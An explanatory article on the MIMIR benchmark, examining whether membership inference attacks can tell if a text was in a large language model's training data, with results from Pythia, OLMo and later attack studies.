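# MIMIR: do membership inference attacks work on large language models?

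## What is membership inference, and how does MIMIR test it?

A membership inference attack scores a text and uses the score to predict whether the text was in a model's training data. *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks* (Watson, Guo and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to a 2008 study of genetic data, in which Homer and colleagues showed that one can detect a single person's DNA in a complex mixture. Shokri and colleagues revived interest in the problem in 2017, this time for machine learning models.

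A large language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) after a stretch of text. Its developer trains it on an enormous corpus, adjusting it to give high probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. Developers rarely publish the corpus, so outsiders who want to know what it contains often have only the model's probabilities to go on. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) measured how much those probabilities reveal about whether a text was in the training corpus in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, and released their texts and code as a benchmark called MIMIR. In most of their settings, five common attacks did barely better than guessing.

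Privacy auditors want such a test because a person's presence in a dataset can itself be private. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of health data, where knowing which group of patients a person belonged to can reveal a diagnosis. Copyright holders want to know whether a developer trained on their books, which *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) investigates for GPT-3. Benchmark makers want to know whether their test questions leaked into training, since a model that was trained on the questions can score higher than its ability warrants. These tests are still in demand, and *Fast-MIA* (Takahashi and Ishihara, 2026) offers a library that runs the attacks more efficiently, with privacy and copyright audits in mind.

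### The game

Yeom and colleagues turned the question into a game, and MIMIR follows its rules closely:

1. A challenger draws a training set from some source of data and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a coin. On heads, the challenger picks a text at random from the training set (a member). On tails, the challenger draws a fresh text from the same source (a non-member).
3. The attacker receives the text, queries the model and computes a score.
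4. The attacker compares the score with a threshold and announces "member" or "non-member". The attacker wins if the verdict matches the coin.

The most important words in step 2 are "same source". If members and non-members come from one source, the text alone gives no information about the coin, and Yeom and colleagues show that any advantage over guessing must then come from the model. In WikiMIA, the benchmark that Shi and colleagues built, the members are by contrast Wikipedia event pages from before 2017, and the non-members are pages about events after the start of 2023. An attacker could do well by looking for recent dates, without querying the model. Such a difference between the two groups, unrelated to training, is called a distribution shift.

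When training and non-training texts come from the same source, their wording gives little sign of which is which. For example, the project page for *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* shows a short biography of a man named Smith, who was born in Berlin, Wisconsin, ran a high school and later worked in insurance. The biography was in the training data, but nothing in its wording indicates that.

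### Five ways to score a text

All five attacks in the original study work from token probabilities and need no access to the model's internal weights. The basic quantity is the loss, the average negative log-probability of a text's N tokens:

L(x) = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

A low loss means the model predicted the text well. In MIMIR's versions of the attacks, a low score always suggests that the text was in the training data.

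**LOSS** uses this number directly as its score, so score(x) = L(x). Training lowers the loss on training texts, so members should on average have lower losses than non-members. But texts also differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to training. Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, note that repetitive text and very simple short sentences get high probabilities whether or not they were in the training data, and that this largely outweighs the effect of training.

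**The reference-based attack** subtracts the loss that a second model, the reference model, gives to the same text: score(x) = L(x) − L_ref(x). The second loss estimates how hard the text is in itself. What remains should be whatever the target model knows about this text in particular. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Text | In the training data? | Target loss | Reference loss | Difference |
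|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plain weather report | No | 1.6 | 1.5 | +0.1 |
| A dense page of organic chemistry | Yes | 3.1 | 3.5 | −0.4 |

On loss alone, the weather report looks like the member. No threshold fixes this, because any cut-off high enough to flag the chemistry page also flags the weather report. Subtracting the reference model's loss reverses their order, and a threshold of −0.2 then classifies both correctly. The correction depends on the reference model never having trained on the chemistry page. If it had, its loss on that page might also be 3.1, and the difference that identifies the page as a member would disappear.

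**The zlib attack** replaces the second model with an ordinary compression program: score(x) = L(x) / zlib(x), where zlib(x) is the length of the compressed text in bytes. Text that repeats one phrase compresses to very few bytes, so the division raises its score and makes it less likely to be classed as a member. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) introduced the method to find memorised passages in text generated by GPT-2. Among 100 of the top-ranked samples, 9 were memorised when the ranking used perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so the same ranking as LOSS), compared with 59 when it used the zlib correction.

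**The neighbourhood attack**, from Mattern and colleagues, compares the text's loss with the average loss of lightly altered copies, called neighbours: score(x) = L(x) − (1/n) Σ L(x̃ᵢ), where x̃₁ … x̃ₙ are the copies. A masked language model makes the copies by filling in blanked-out words; MIMIR uses BERT and blanks 5% of the text. A copy that swaps one reasonable word for another should be about as probable as the original, so if the original's loss is much lower than its neighbours', the target model has probably learned that exact wording.

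**Min-K% Prob**, from Shi and colleagues, ignores most of the text. It takes the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and averages the negative log-probability over those alone:

score(x) = (1/E) Σ −log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), summed over the E least likely tokens

An unseen text tends to contain a few words that the model rates as very improbable, such as an odd name or an unexpected figure. Such words should be rarer in a text from the training data, because the model was trained on them in that context. A plain average makes this difference hard to detect, because it includes hundreds of easily predicted tokens. The score therefore uses only the least probable k percent of tokens. Shi and colleagues tried values of k from 10 to 50 and chose 20, as did Duan and colleagues, so a text of 250 tokens is judged on 50 of them.

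### Two measures of success

AUC is the chance that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1.0 is perfect. It doesn't require choosing a threshold, so it is useful for comparing attacks. But it averages over every possible threshold, including ones nobody would use because they would wrongly flag half of all non-members as members.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with average accuracy using two imaginary attacks. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses about everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Their average accuracy is identical, but the first is a serious breach for the people it identifies and the second is useless. The LOSS attack had a similar problem when tested against an image classifier.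 It was 60% accurate overall but only 48% accurate on the 1% of images with the lowest losses, which it rated most likely to be members, so its accuracy came from recognising non-members. More recently, *ImpMIA* (2025) reports two attacks on image classifiers that both have an AUC of about 0.81, though one finds far more members when false positives must be very rare.

Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, such as 1%. The threshold is set so that the attack wrongly flags 1% of non-members, and the attack's score is the share of members it flags, which would be 1% for random guessing.

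Anyone who accuses a developer of training on a particular document needs to know the attack's true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. A flag multiplies the odds that a document is a member by the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate. Those odds usually start low, because most samples in real applications are non-members, as Watson and colleagues point out. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in a hundred candidate documents is a member. If an attack catches 2% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, a flagged document has about a 2% chance of being a member. If the attack catches 50% at the same false-positive rate, the chance is about 34%, which is still short of proof. AUC does not provide the two rates needed for this calculation.

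### How Duan and colleagues built the benchmark

Testing an attack requires a model whose training data is public, and text that its developer held back from the same sources. The Pile, an 800-gigabyte text collection that Gao and colleagues published for training language models, provides both kinds of text because it is divided into a training split and a test split. Duan and colleagues chose seven of its sources: Pile-CC (general web pages), Wikipedia, PubMed Central and ArXiv (academic papers), HackerNews (forum discussions), GitHub (code) and DM Mathematics (maths problems). They also sampled from the Pile as a whole.

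The researchers drew 1,000 members from the training split and 1,000 non-members from the test split for each source, and 10,000 of each for the whole Pile. They used only documents of more than 100 words and kept at most the first 200 words of each. They set these limits because Shi and colleagues had found longer texts easier to detect, so widely varying lengths would make the comparison less clear.

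The sample sizes limit how reliably the results can show small differences. With 1,000 texts on each side, an attack that guesses at random will have an AUC within about 0.025 of 0.5 95% of the time, so a score of 0.52 on one source is weak evidence by itself that the attack works. With 10,000 texts on each side, the margin shrinks to about 0.008. The true-positive rate at 1% false positives is less reliable, because the threshold for a single source depends on only the ten most member-like non-members.

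The last step in the construction removes non-members that are nearly copies of training text. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and a text of m words contains m − n + 1 of them. The n-gram overlap of a text is the share of its n-grams that occur somewhere in the training data. Duan and colleagues removed any candidate non-member with more than 80% overlap for n = 13. A 200-word text has 188 13-grams, so they removed it if 151 or more occurred in the training data. The matches can come from different documents, so a text could in principle reach 100% overlap without having been in the training data. To search the whole Pile, the team used a Bloom filter, a compact index that occasionally reports a false match but never misses a real one.

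This overlap filtering is different from deduplication, although the paper calls its filter "additional deduplication" at one point. Deduplication changes the model by removing repeated documents from the data before training, so that the model is trained on a much-copied software licence fewer times. Overlap filtering changes only which non-members the attacker has to tell apart from members.

The main targets are the Pythia models, an openly released family with 160 million, 1.4 billion, 2.8 billion, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). EleutherAI, the research group behind them, trained one set on the original Pile and another on a deduplicated Pile. For the original set, Duan and colleagues attacked the final models, which had trained for about 0.9 epochs, or slightly less than one full pass over the data. The deduplicated set had trained for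 more than one epoch, so they attacked the copy of each model saved closest to one epoch, after roughly 208 billion tokens.

The reference-based attack also needs a second model, ideally one trained on the same kind of text as the target but with no documents in common. Mattern and colleagues had shown that the choice of reference matters a lot. Against a GPT-2 model that they had trained further on news summaries, the attack caught 18.9% of members at a 1% false positive rate when the reference was trained on other summaries from the same collection, and 4.2% when it was plain GPT-2. For a target trained on a broad range of web text, an ideal reference hardly exists, because training corpora overlap. Duan and colleagues tried eight candidates and kept the one with the best overall results, StableLM-Base-Alpha-3B-v2, a 3-billion-parameter model whose training data includes part of the Pile.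 They guess that it works because its far larger corpus helps it estimate how hard unfamiliar text is. Choosing the reference by its results favours the attack, if anything, yet its scores are still low.

### The release, and where its labels hold

MIMIR consists of a Python package on GitHub and the texts on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. Users can supply their own target model, dataset or attack. By April 2024 the *MIMIR* package had two attacks beyond the original five, Min-K%++ and gradient norm. Min-K%++ rescales each token's log-probability before selecting the lowest ones. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that this requires the model's probabilities for its entire vocabulary, which closed models such as GPT-3 do not provide. Gradient norm scores a text by how strongly one more training step on it would change the model's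 weights, so it requires access to the weights. Two years later the *MIMIR* repository listed nine attacks, including DC-PDD, which adjusts token probabilities for how common each token is in a large body of text.

The texts for each of the seven sources come in three splits, named after the filter that produced them. The split ngram_13_0.8 applies the 80% rule described above. In ngram_13_0.2, no non-member shares more than 20% of its 13-grams with the training data. The split ngram_7_0.2 sets the same limit for 7-grams, which makes it the strictest because short runs of words recur far more often than long ones. Strict filtering leaves only non-members that look unlike the training data, which breaks the same-source rule and raises the attacks' scores. Duan and colleagues used it to study why attacks fail and wrote that they were not suggesting other researchers alter their benchmarks this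 way. However, the sample code on the *MIMIR* data card loads ngram_7_0.2. Anyone who copies that line gets an easier test than the one behind the study's main results, so two papers that report "MIMIR scores" may have used different splits and not be comparable.

Researchers still rely on the benchmark. *Gap-K%* (2026), for example, tests a new attack on MIMIR and WikiMIA as the two representative datasets for the task. MIMIR's labels apply only to the Pile. "Member" means that a text is in the Pile's training split, and "non-member" means that it is in the test split and passed the filter. Both labels can be wrong for a model trained on a different web crawl. For example, a held-back Wikipedia article is a public web page that another developer may have collected. The data card lists OPT, a model family from Meta, as a suitable model, but Duan and colleagues describe OPT's training data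 as containing only several of the Pile's datasets, such as Wikipedia, DM Mathematics and HackerNews. A user who wants to attack OPT therefore has to check, source by source, whether the texts marked as members were in its training data.

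## How well did the attacks do, and what explains the scores?

In 2024 Duan and colleagues ran all five attacks against the Pythia models trained on the deduplicated Pile. Outside GitHub, no attack reached an AUC of 0.6 at any model size. These are the scores against the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters:

| Source | LOSS | Reference | Min-K% | zlib | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
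| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.579 | 0.517 | 0.524 | 0.520 |
| Pile-CC | 0.516 | 0.582 | 0.521 | 0.517 | 0.514 |
| PubMed Central | 0.506 | 0.559 | 0.512 | 0.506 | 0.497 |
| ArXiv | 0.527 | 0.555 | 0.530 | 0.521 | 0.519 |
| HackerNews | 0.518 | 0.565 | 0.533 | 0.512 | 0.515 |
| DM Mathematics | 0.485 | 0.512 | 0.495 | 0.481 | 0.475 |
| GitHub | 0.678 | 0.559 | 0.683 | 0.690 | 0.660 |
| Whole Pile | 0.513 | 0.558 | 0.521 | 0.515 | 0.511 |

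Most single-source scores outside GitHub fall within the 0.025 margin expected from guessing. The main exception is the reference-based attack, whose score of 0.579 on Wikipedia is well outside that margin. This means training left some trace in the model's losses.

The trace is of little use for accusing anyone of training on a particular text. With the threshold set to allow 1% false positives, the same attack on the same Wikipedia texts had a true-positive rate of 0.6%. In a test with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, it would catch about 6 members and wrongly flag 10 non-members. Flagging texts at random would catch about 10 members with as many false positives. That difference is too small to show that the attack is worse than chance, but its advantage in AUC doesn't come from the texts it rates most likely to be members. At this false-positive rate, no attack caught as many as 3%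 of members on any source except GitHub.

Two other model families gave similar results. On Wikipedia, the best attack scored 0.545 against the 2.7-billion-parameter model from GPT-Neo, an earlier EleutherAI family also trained on the Pile. OLMo is a family of open models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, trained on a different corpus, Dolma. No attack on the 7-billion-parameter model scored above 0.5 on Dolma's Wikipedia texts, and LOSS scored 0.463 on Reddit posts. Training lowers the loss on members, so it can hardly explain a score below 0.5. The OLMo members and non-members probably differed in some other way, though Duan and colleagues don't settle on a cause.

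### Amount of data, epochs, recency and model size

EleutherAI saved copies of each Pythia model during training, and Duan and colleagues used them to test whether more training data makes the attacks weaker. They attacked a copy from every 5,000 training steps, or roughly every 10 billion tokens. They used the same non-members for every copy. They took the members from the 100 steps just before each copy was saved, so that every copy had processed its members equally recently.

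AUC started near 0.5, rose sharply within the first few thousand training steps and then slowly declined. The researchers suggest that a model predicts all text badly at the start, including members. Soon afterwards it can overfit, because it has many parameters relative to the small amount of text it has processed. As it processes more data, it generalises better and the gap between members and non-members closes. The 2.8-billion-parameter model doesn't fit this account, because attacks on it stayed near 0.5 throughout training, and nobody has explained why.

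Within a single training run, other things, such as the learning rate, change along with the amount of data, so separately trained models are better evidence. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of models on different amounts of deduplicated web text and attacked each with LOSS. They estimate that models of this type can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. Once the dataset is much larger than a model's capacity, the attack's success falls along an S-shaped curve from near-perfect to guessing.

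To check the curve, the researchers picked dataset sizes for which it predicted particular scores, then trained new models on datasets of those sizes. They measured success by F1, which combines precision and recall. In their set-up, guessing gives an F1 of 0.5.

| Predicted F1 | Observed, 1.5 billion parameters | Observed, 124 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
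| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

The prediction was good at both ends of the curve but poor in the steep middle, where the smaller model's result was 9 points off. The bottom row corresponds to about 7 training tokens per parameter, because the curve is based on 64-token texts. When Duan and colleagues attacked the Pythia models, the 12-billion-parameter model had processed about 17 tokens per parameter and the 160-million model about 1,300. The curve therefore roughly predicts the near-random LOSS scores on MIMIR. But it describes only the simplest attack on an average text, and a better attack, or an attack on an unusual text, could do better.

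Data size has a less regular effect on a stronger attack. In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) compared each target with 128 reference models of their own, about half of which had trained on the text being tested. The targets were 140-million-parameter models trained for one pass on 50,000 to 10 million texts. AUC peaked at 0.753 for about 1 million texts and was below 0.7 at the smallest and largest sizes. One pass over 50,000 texts may be too little training for a model to learn much about any of them, as in the first steps of the Pythia runs.

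Repeating the data has a clearer effect. Duan and colleagues attacked a group of 2.8-billion-parameter models from Datablations, a collection built to study training on repeated data. The models trained on web text for 1 to 14 epochs, and attack success rose roughly in line with the number of epochs. But every model processed 55 billion tokens, so the 14-epoch model saw only about 4 billion distinct tokens. The rise could in principle come from the smaller dataset rather than the repetition.

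An experiment by Hayes and colleagues shows fairly conclusively that repeating the training data raises the AUC, while halving the dataset hardly matters. A 44-million-parameter model trained once on the full dataset gave an AUC of 0.620. A model of the same design trained on half the dataset gave 0.628 after one pass and 0.744 after the second. In a longer run on a 140-million-parameter model, AUC rose from 0.573 after the first epoch to 0.797 after the tenth. However, the gain is mostly in the middle of the ranking. At very low false-positive rates, the second pass over the half-size dataset brought no significant improvement.

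Duan and colleagues attacked a model from SILO, a family trained on openly licensed text, at successive points in its training. Attack success on HackerNews rose over the first few epochs and then levelled off or fell, while on DM Mathematics it fell as training went on. The researchers offer two possible explanations, which they did not test. The model is fairly small and may have fitted the larger sources instead, since HackerNews and DM Mathematics made up only 5.9% and 3.5% of the training data. Maths problems may also be hard to memorise individually because they reuse the same digits and variables.

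Models also partly forget texts they saw earlier in training. Against the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model at the end of one epoch, the attacks did slightly better on members from the last stretch of training, and their success declined to a plateau for members seen earlier. Hayes and colleagues saw the same pattern with their stronger attack, which recognised members only about half the time for much of the run and did better on texts processed near the end. MIMIR's members are a random sample of the whole training set, so most of them were seen early enough to fall on the plateau.

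Larger Pythia models were somewhat easier to attack. The reference-based attack on Wikipedia scored 0.515 against the 160-million-parameter model and 0.579 against the 12-billion one. However, all of these models trained on the same data, so the larger ones also had more parameters per token. Hayes and colleagues found that larger models were consistently more exposed when every model trained on the same 8.3 million texts, but not when the data grew in proportion to the model, at 20 tokens per parameter. In that second test, AUC was 0.699 at 85 million parameters, 0.547 at 489 million, 0.654 at 604 million and 0.553 at about 1 billion. A larger model is therefore not necessarily easier to attack if its developer also trains it on more data, as developers usually do.

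### Deduplication and overlap filtering have opposite effects

In the 2024 study, deduplicating the data weakens the attacks but does not by itself make them fail. Filtering non-members is a separate step, and it makes the attacks look better.

The attacks are weak even against models trained on the original Pile, and deduplicating the training data lowers their success modestly, as one would expect if repetition helps them. On Wikipedia at 12 billion parameters, the reference-based attack scored 0.639 against the model trained on the original Pile and 0.579 against the one trained on the deduplicated Pile. LOSS fell from 0.535 to 0.516. On Pile-CC, however, the reference-based attack did slightly better against the deduplicated model, scoring 0.582 compared with 0.567.

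To measure the effect of overlap filtering, Duan and colleagues repeated their tests on the 12-billion-parameter deduplicated model after discarding every non-member that shared more than 20% of its 7-grams with the training data:

| Source | LOSS, standard filter | LOSS, strict filter | Reference, standard filter | Reference, strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.666 | 0.579 | 0.677 |
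| PubMed Central | 0.506 | 0.780 | 0.559 | 0.595 |
| ArXiv | 0.527 | 0.787 | 0.555 | 0.715 |
| Pile-CC | 0.516 | 0.574 | 0.582 | 0.644 |
| GitHub | 0.678 | 0.878 | 0.559 | 0.615 |

The LOSS attack's score on PubMed Central rose from chance level to 0.780, with no change to the model, when the non-members were limited to texts that share less than 20% of their 7-grams with the training data. Medical papers reuse so many phrases that held-out PubMed texts share 41% on average, so texts below 20% are unusual, and the model predicts them less well. LOSS is therefore separating typical papers, which happen to be the members, from atypical ones.

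The reference-based attack gained far less on PubMed, going from 0.559 to 0.595. This supports the same explanation, because an unusual paper is also hard for the reference model to predict, so subtracting that model's loss cancels most of the apparent signal.

Duan and colleagues ran this experiment to test whether overlap itself helps explain why the attacks fail. If 40% of a non-member's phrases occur in the training data, the model has in a sense trained on much of it, and the distinction between member and non-member becomes less clear. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it, because removing the overlapping texts also removes the typical ones, and either change would raise the scores. The evidence for the effect of repeated training is stronger, because Hayes and colleagues varied the number of training passes while drawing members and non-members from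 the same source.

The GitHub exception has a similar cause. Code is full of copyright notices, standard function definitions and HTML tags, and held-back GitHub files share an average of 77% of their 7-grams with the training data. Even MIMIR's standard 80% filter therefore removes many ordinary code files and keeps unusual ones. One remaining GitHub non-member is a news report in Burmese from a language-resource repository. Files like this explain at least part of the zlib attack's AUC of 0.690 and its 17.4% true-positive rate at 1% false positives. In *SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024), a classifier that only counts words and never queries the model scored 0.679 on the same GitHub split.

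The effect of strict filtering also shows in newer papers. Yi and Li (2026), in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, report results on a 7-gram version of MIMIR. Against the 6.9-billion-parameter deduplicated Pythia model, LOSS averages 0.744 over the seven sources, compared with about 0.53 in the original study's main results. On DM Mathematics it scores 0.929, compared with 0.485 in the original. LOSS even has the highest average of all the attacks Yi and Li compare at that model size, including more elaborate ones, as one would expect if attacks do well on the benchmark mostly by spotting unusual text. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, also use the 7-gram setting.

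### Non-members from a later date

Before MIMIR, several researchers had reported much better results. Shi and colleagues, for example, reported an AUC of 0.74 against a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model on WikiMIA, where the non-members describe later events than the members. To test how much such a date gap could contribute, Duan and colleagues kept their Wikipedia members, which come from before March 2020, and replaced the non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards.

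Every attack improved. Against the 12-billion-parameter model, LOSS rose from 0.516 to 0.680 and the reference-based attack from 0.579 to 0.796. The reference-based attack gained the most, though it had gained little from strict filtering on PubMed. The researchers suggest this is because their reference model had trained on more recent data, including a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia. New names and topics would be unfamiliar to Pythia but less so to the reference model, so subtracting the reference model's loss wouldn't cancel their effect on Pythia's loss.

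The researchers then set the reference-based attack's threshold to give 1% false positives on the newer articles and applied it to the original non-members, which come from the same period as the members. The false-positive rate rose to 7.5%. For LOSS, it rose to 9.8%. A threshold set this way mostly detects whether a text is old, so it is more likely to wrongly flag old texts that were never in the training data.

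The ArXiv results suggest that even a short gap in dates between members and non-members can raise the scores. The Pile's ArXiv papers end in July 2020. The AUC was 0.723 with non-members from August 2020 and 0.795 with non-members from June 2023. Even in the August 2020 test, a typical member was much older than a typical non-member, because the members were spread over all the earlier years. Average 7-gram overlap with the training data was 39.3% for the original non-members, 22.7% for the August 2020 papers and 20.5% for the June 2023 papers. That last drop is too small to explain the further rise in AUC, and the researchers suspect that changing topics and giveaways such as dates and references contributed.

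Duan and colleagues acknowledge that telling old training texts from new ones can be useful in itself, but it doesn't show whether a model trained on one particular old text and not on another. They couldn't confirm that date gaps produced the earlier high scores, because they had neither the exact non-members nor the code to recreate them, and the LLaMA developers hadn't released the training data needed to measure overlap. Their experiment shows that a date gap is enough to produce scores that high, so it is a likely but unproven explanation for the earlier successes.

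## Have stronger attacks or better-controlled tests changed the result?

If high scores come mostly from differences between the member and non-member texts, a classifier that never queries the language model should match them. Das, Zhang and Tramèr tested this in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024). Using only the texts, their simple classifiers beat the best published attacks on several benchmarks whose makers had collected the non-members afterwards. MIMIR takes both groups from the Pile, so such a classifier should fail to tell them apart unless the overlap filter has introduced a difference.

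Chang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2024) ran this check on MIMIR in *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models*. They trained a blind classifier, whose only input is which words a text contains, on 30% of the labelled texts and tested it on the rest.

They compared it with CAMIA, their own attack, which uses the sequence of token losses as well as the average. For example, it measures how quickly the loss falls over a text, and how much it drops when the model receives the same text twice in a row. One version combines these signals by a fixed rule, and the other learns to combine them from labelled members and non-members. The table gives the AUC of the better version against a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model.

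| Source | Blind, strict 7-gram split | CAMIA, strict 7-gram split | Blind, standard split | CAMIA, standard split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DM Mathematics | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| GitHub | 0.82 | 0.91 | not reported | not reported |
| ArXiv | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| PubMed Central | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Pile-CC | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| HackerNews | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

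The strict split (ngram_7_0.2) fails the check on four of the six sources, because word counts alone separate members from non-members well. On the intermediate split (ngram_13_0.2), the blind classifier scores 0.79 on GitHub and 0.67 on DM Mathematics but is at chance on the other sources. The standard split (ngram_13_0.8) passes on all five sources that Chang and colleagues report. On GitHub, though, the word-counting classifier of Meeus and colleagues did as well as LOSS on the standard split, so LOSS's score there is not evidence that it detects training data.

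### Newer attacks on MIMIR

CAMIA's best AUC, 0.95, therefore comes from a split where a blind classifier reaches 0.86. On the strict ArXiv texts, CAMIA catches 33% of members at 1% false positives, compared with 13% for LOSS and none for the blind classifier. These results look harder to dismiss, but CAMIA may still be recognising unusual text, since a language model's losses are probably better for that than the blind classifier's word counts. If CAMIA were detecting training, much of its advantage should survive on the standard split. There the same version catches 1.3% of ArXiv members, and neither version catches more than 1.9% on any source.

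Tao and Shokri (2025), in *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA*, compare the target's probability for each token with a reference model's. They add a term for how much the two models' predictions differ over the whole vocabulary, then combine the token scores into one score for the text. On the standard split, InfoRMIA's best AUC is 0.708, on GitHub against the deduplicated 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, which is below the zlib attack's 0.722 on the same texts. Averaged over all seven sources, InfoRMIA scores between 0.52 and 0.54, depending on the target's size and the method of combining token scores.

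InfoRMIA has the highest average true-positive rate at 1% false positives on three of the four model sizes tested, tying with another attack on one of those three. However, this average is at most 3.7%, and most of it comes from GitHub. Outside GitHub, the attack never identifies more than 1.8% of members.

The choice of reference model probably limits the attack. Tao and Shokri used a copy of the smallest Pythia model they tested, saved after a single training step. Such a model has learned almost nothing, so its loss is hardly lower on easy texts than on difficult ones. When they used this model in the ordinary reference-based attack, the scores were almost identical to those of LOSS.

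Tao and Shokri also found a fault in the benchmark's code. ReCaLL, one of the attacks added to MIMIR, puts known non-members in front of every text it scores. MIMIR's version takes these non-members from the test set, which leaks some of the labels to the attack, so Tao and Shokri left ReCaLL out of their comparison.

Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, correct the loss for the model's uncertainty. Their score is the average of

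loss − λ × entropy

over the first occurrence of each distinct token, where entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens, and λ sets the size of the correction. A low loss is stronger evidence of membership where the model was uncertain, because a confident model also predicts plenty of unseen text well. The name comes from the formula for free energy in physics, which has the same form.

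Ke and colleagues report an average AUC up to 3.5% higher than that of earlier detectors. Their test sets include WikiMIA, where the date gap makes high scores hard to interpret. Even if the whole gain carried over to MIMIR's standard split, the average AUC there would stay below 0.6.

### LiRA

The attacks on MIMIR might fail because training leaves too little trace, or because they are poor at finding it. To separate these possibilities, Hayes and colleagues used LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack, which is far too expensive for ordinary use. It works as follows:

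1. The attacker takes a pool of texts that includes the text in question and trains many reference models, each on a random half of the pool. About half of these models have then trained on the text.
2. The attacker computes the text's loss under every reference model. This gives one group of losses from models that trained on the text and another from models that did not.
3. The attacker fits a bell curve to each group.
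4. The attacker computes the text's loss under the target model and compares the heights of the two curves at that value:

Λ(x) = p_in(L(x)) / p_out(L(x))

A ratio above 1 suggests that the text was a member. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a text's loss averages 2.90 under models that trained on it and 2.94 under models that did not, with a standard deviation of 0.04 in both groups. If the target's loss is 2.89, the ratio is about 2.1, which roughly doubles the odds of membership but is far from proof. A single reference model estimates only how hard a text is to predict. LiRA also estimates how much training on the text lowers its loss and how much the loss varies between training runs.

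Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web text. Members and non-members were random halves of one pool, so no distribution shift could help the attack. When the amount of data grew in proportion to the model, a single pass over the data left a detectable trace, with an AUC always above 0.5 but never as high as 0.7.

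More reference models would not have helped much. The AUC rose from 0.594 with 4 reference models to 0.678 with 64, but doubling the number from 128 to 256 improved it by only 0.2%. Tao and Shokri object that Hayes and colleagues incorrectly implemented RMIA, a rival to LiRA that InfoRMIA builds on. But they also find that RMIA and LiRA perform about equally well when many reference models are available, so the limit doesn't seem specific to LiRA.

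The researchers exceeded an AUC of 0.7 only by departing from usual training practice, for example by repeating the data. A 140-million-parameter model gave an AUC of 0.678 after one epoch in one experiment and 0.573 in another. The researchers attribute the difference to the learning rate (how far each training step moves the model's weights).

LiRA is unreliable on individual texts. Of the 1,000 texts it rated most likely to be members, 713 were members, compared with about half of the whole pool. For many members, LiRA's classification could change when the researchers retrained the target model with the data in a different order.

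An outside auditor could not run this attack on a commercial model, because it requires the developer's training recipe and hundreds of training runs. The attack's scores are better understood as a rough upper bound for attacks that need fewer resources on models of this kind.

### A randomised experiment on OLMo 2

Hayes and colleagues trained small research models from scratch. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) instead experimented on part of the training of a real model, OLMo 2 1B. This 1-billion-parameter model comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the model's training data and the order in which the model processes it. After pretraining on 4 trillion tokens, the model goes through a "mid-training" stage of 50 billion tokens.

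The researchers re-ran this stage from the published checkpoint with the same data in the same order, but replaced 0.2% of the chunks with their own documents. They drew these documents from 7,814 pairs matched on source, length and difficulty, flipping a coin to decide which document of each pair to insert. The model from the institute's own run served as the counterfactual, since it was nearly identical but had not trained on the inserted documents.

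The main results are based on 4,832 pairs of arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and StackExchange posts that were new to the model. The researchers added a single copy of one document from each pair to the training data. To check that the documents were new, they searched all the training data for shared passages of 40 words or more and replaced any document that had one.

On average, inserting a document lowered its loss by 0.0221 more than its partner's, which makes each token about 2% more probable. The inserted document improved more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs. The effect is real, but it varies so much between documents that it is rarely enough to identify an individual document as inserted.

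The main attack subtracts a reference model's loss from the target's, as in MIMIR. A second, standardised score divides this difference by an estimate of its random error, which gives more weight to a small but consistent shift over many tokens. The last two columns show the share of members detected at a 1% false positive rate.

| Reference model and score | AUC | One threshold for all | One threshold per domain |
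|---|---|---|---|
| Exact counterfactual, plain | 0.767 | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Exact counterfactual, standardised | 0.778 | 8.8% | 31.4% |
| Same recipe and data, different order, plain | 0.745 | 3.7% | 8.2% |
| Same recipe and data, different order, standardised | 0.725 | 8.1% | 20.2% |
| Checkpoint from before mid-training, plain | 0.603 | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| Checkpoint from before mid-training, standardised | 0.562 | 2.0% | 2.6% |
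| None (LOSS) | 0.519 | 1.4% | not reported |

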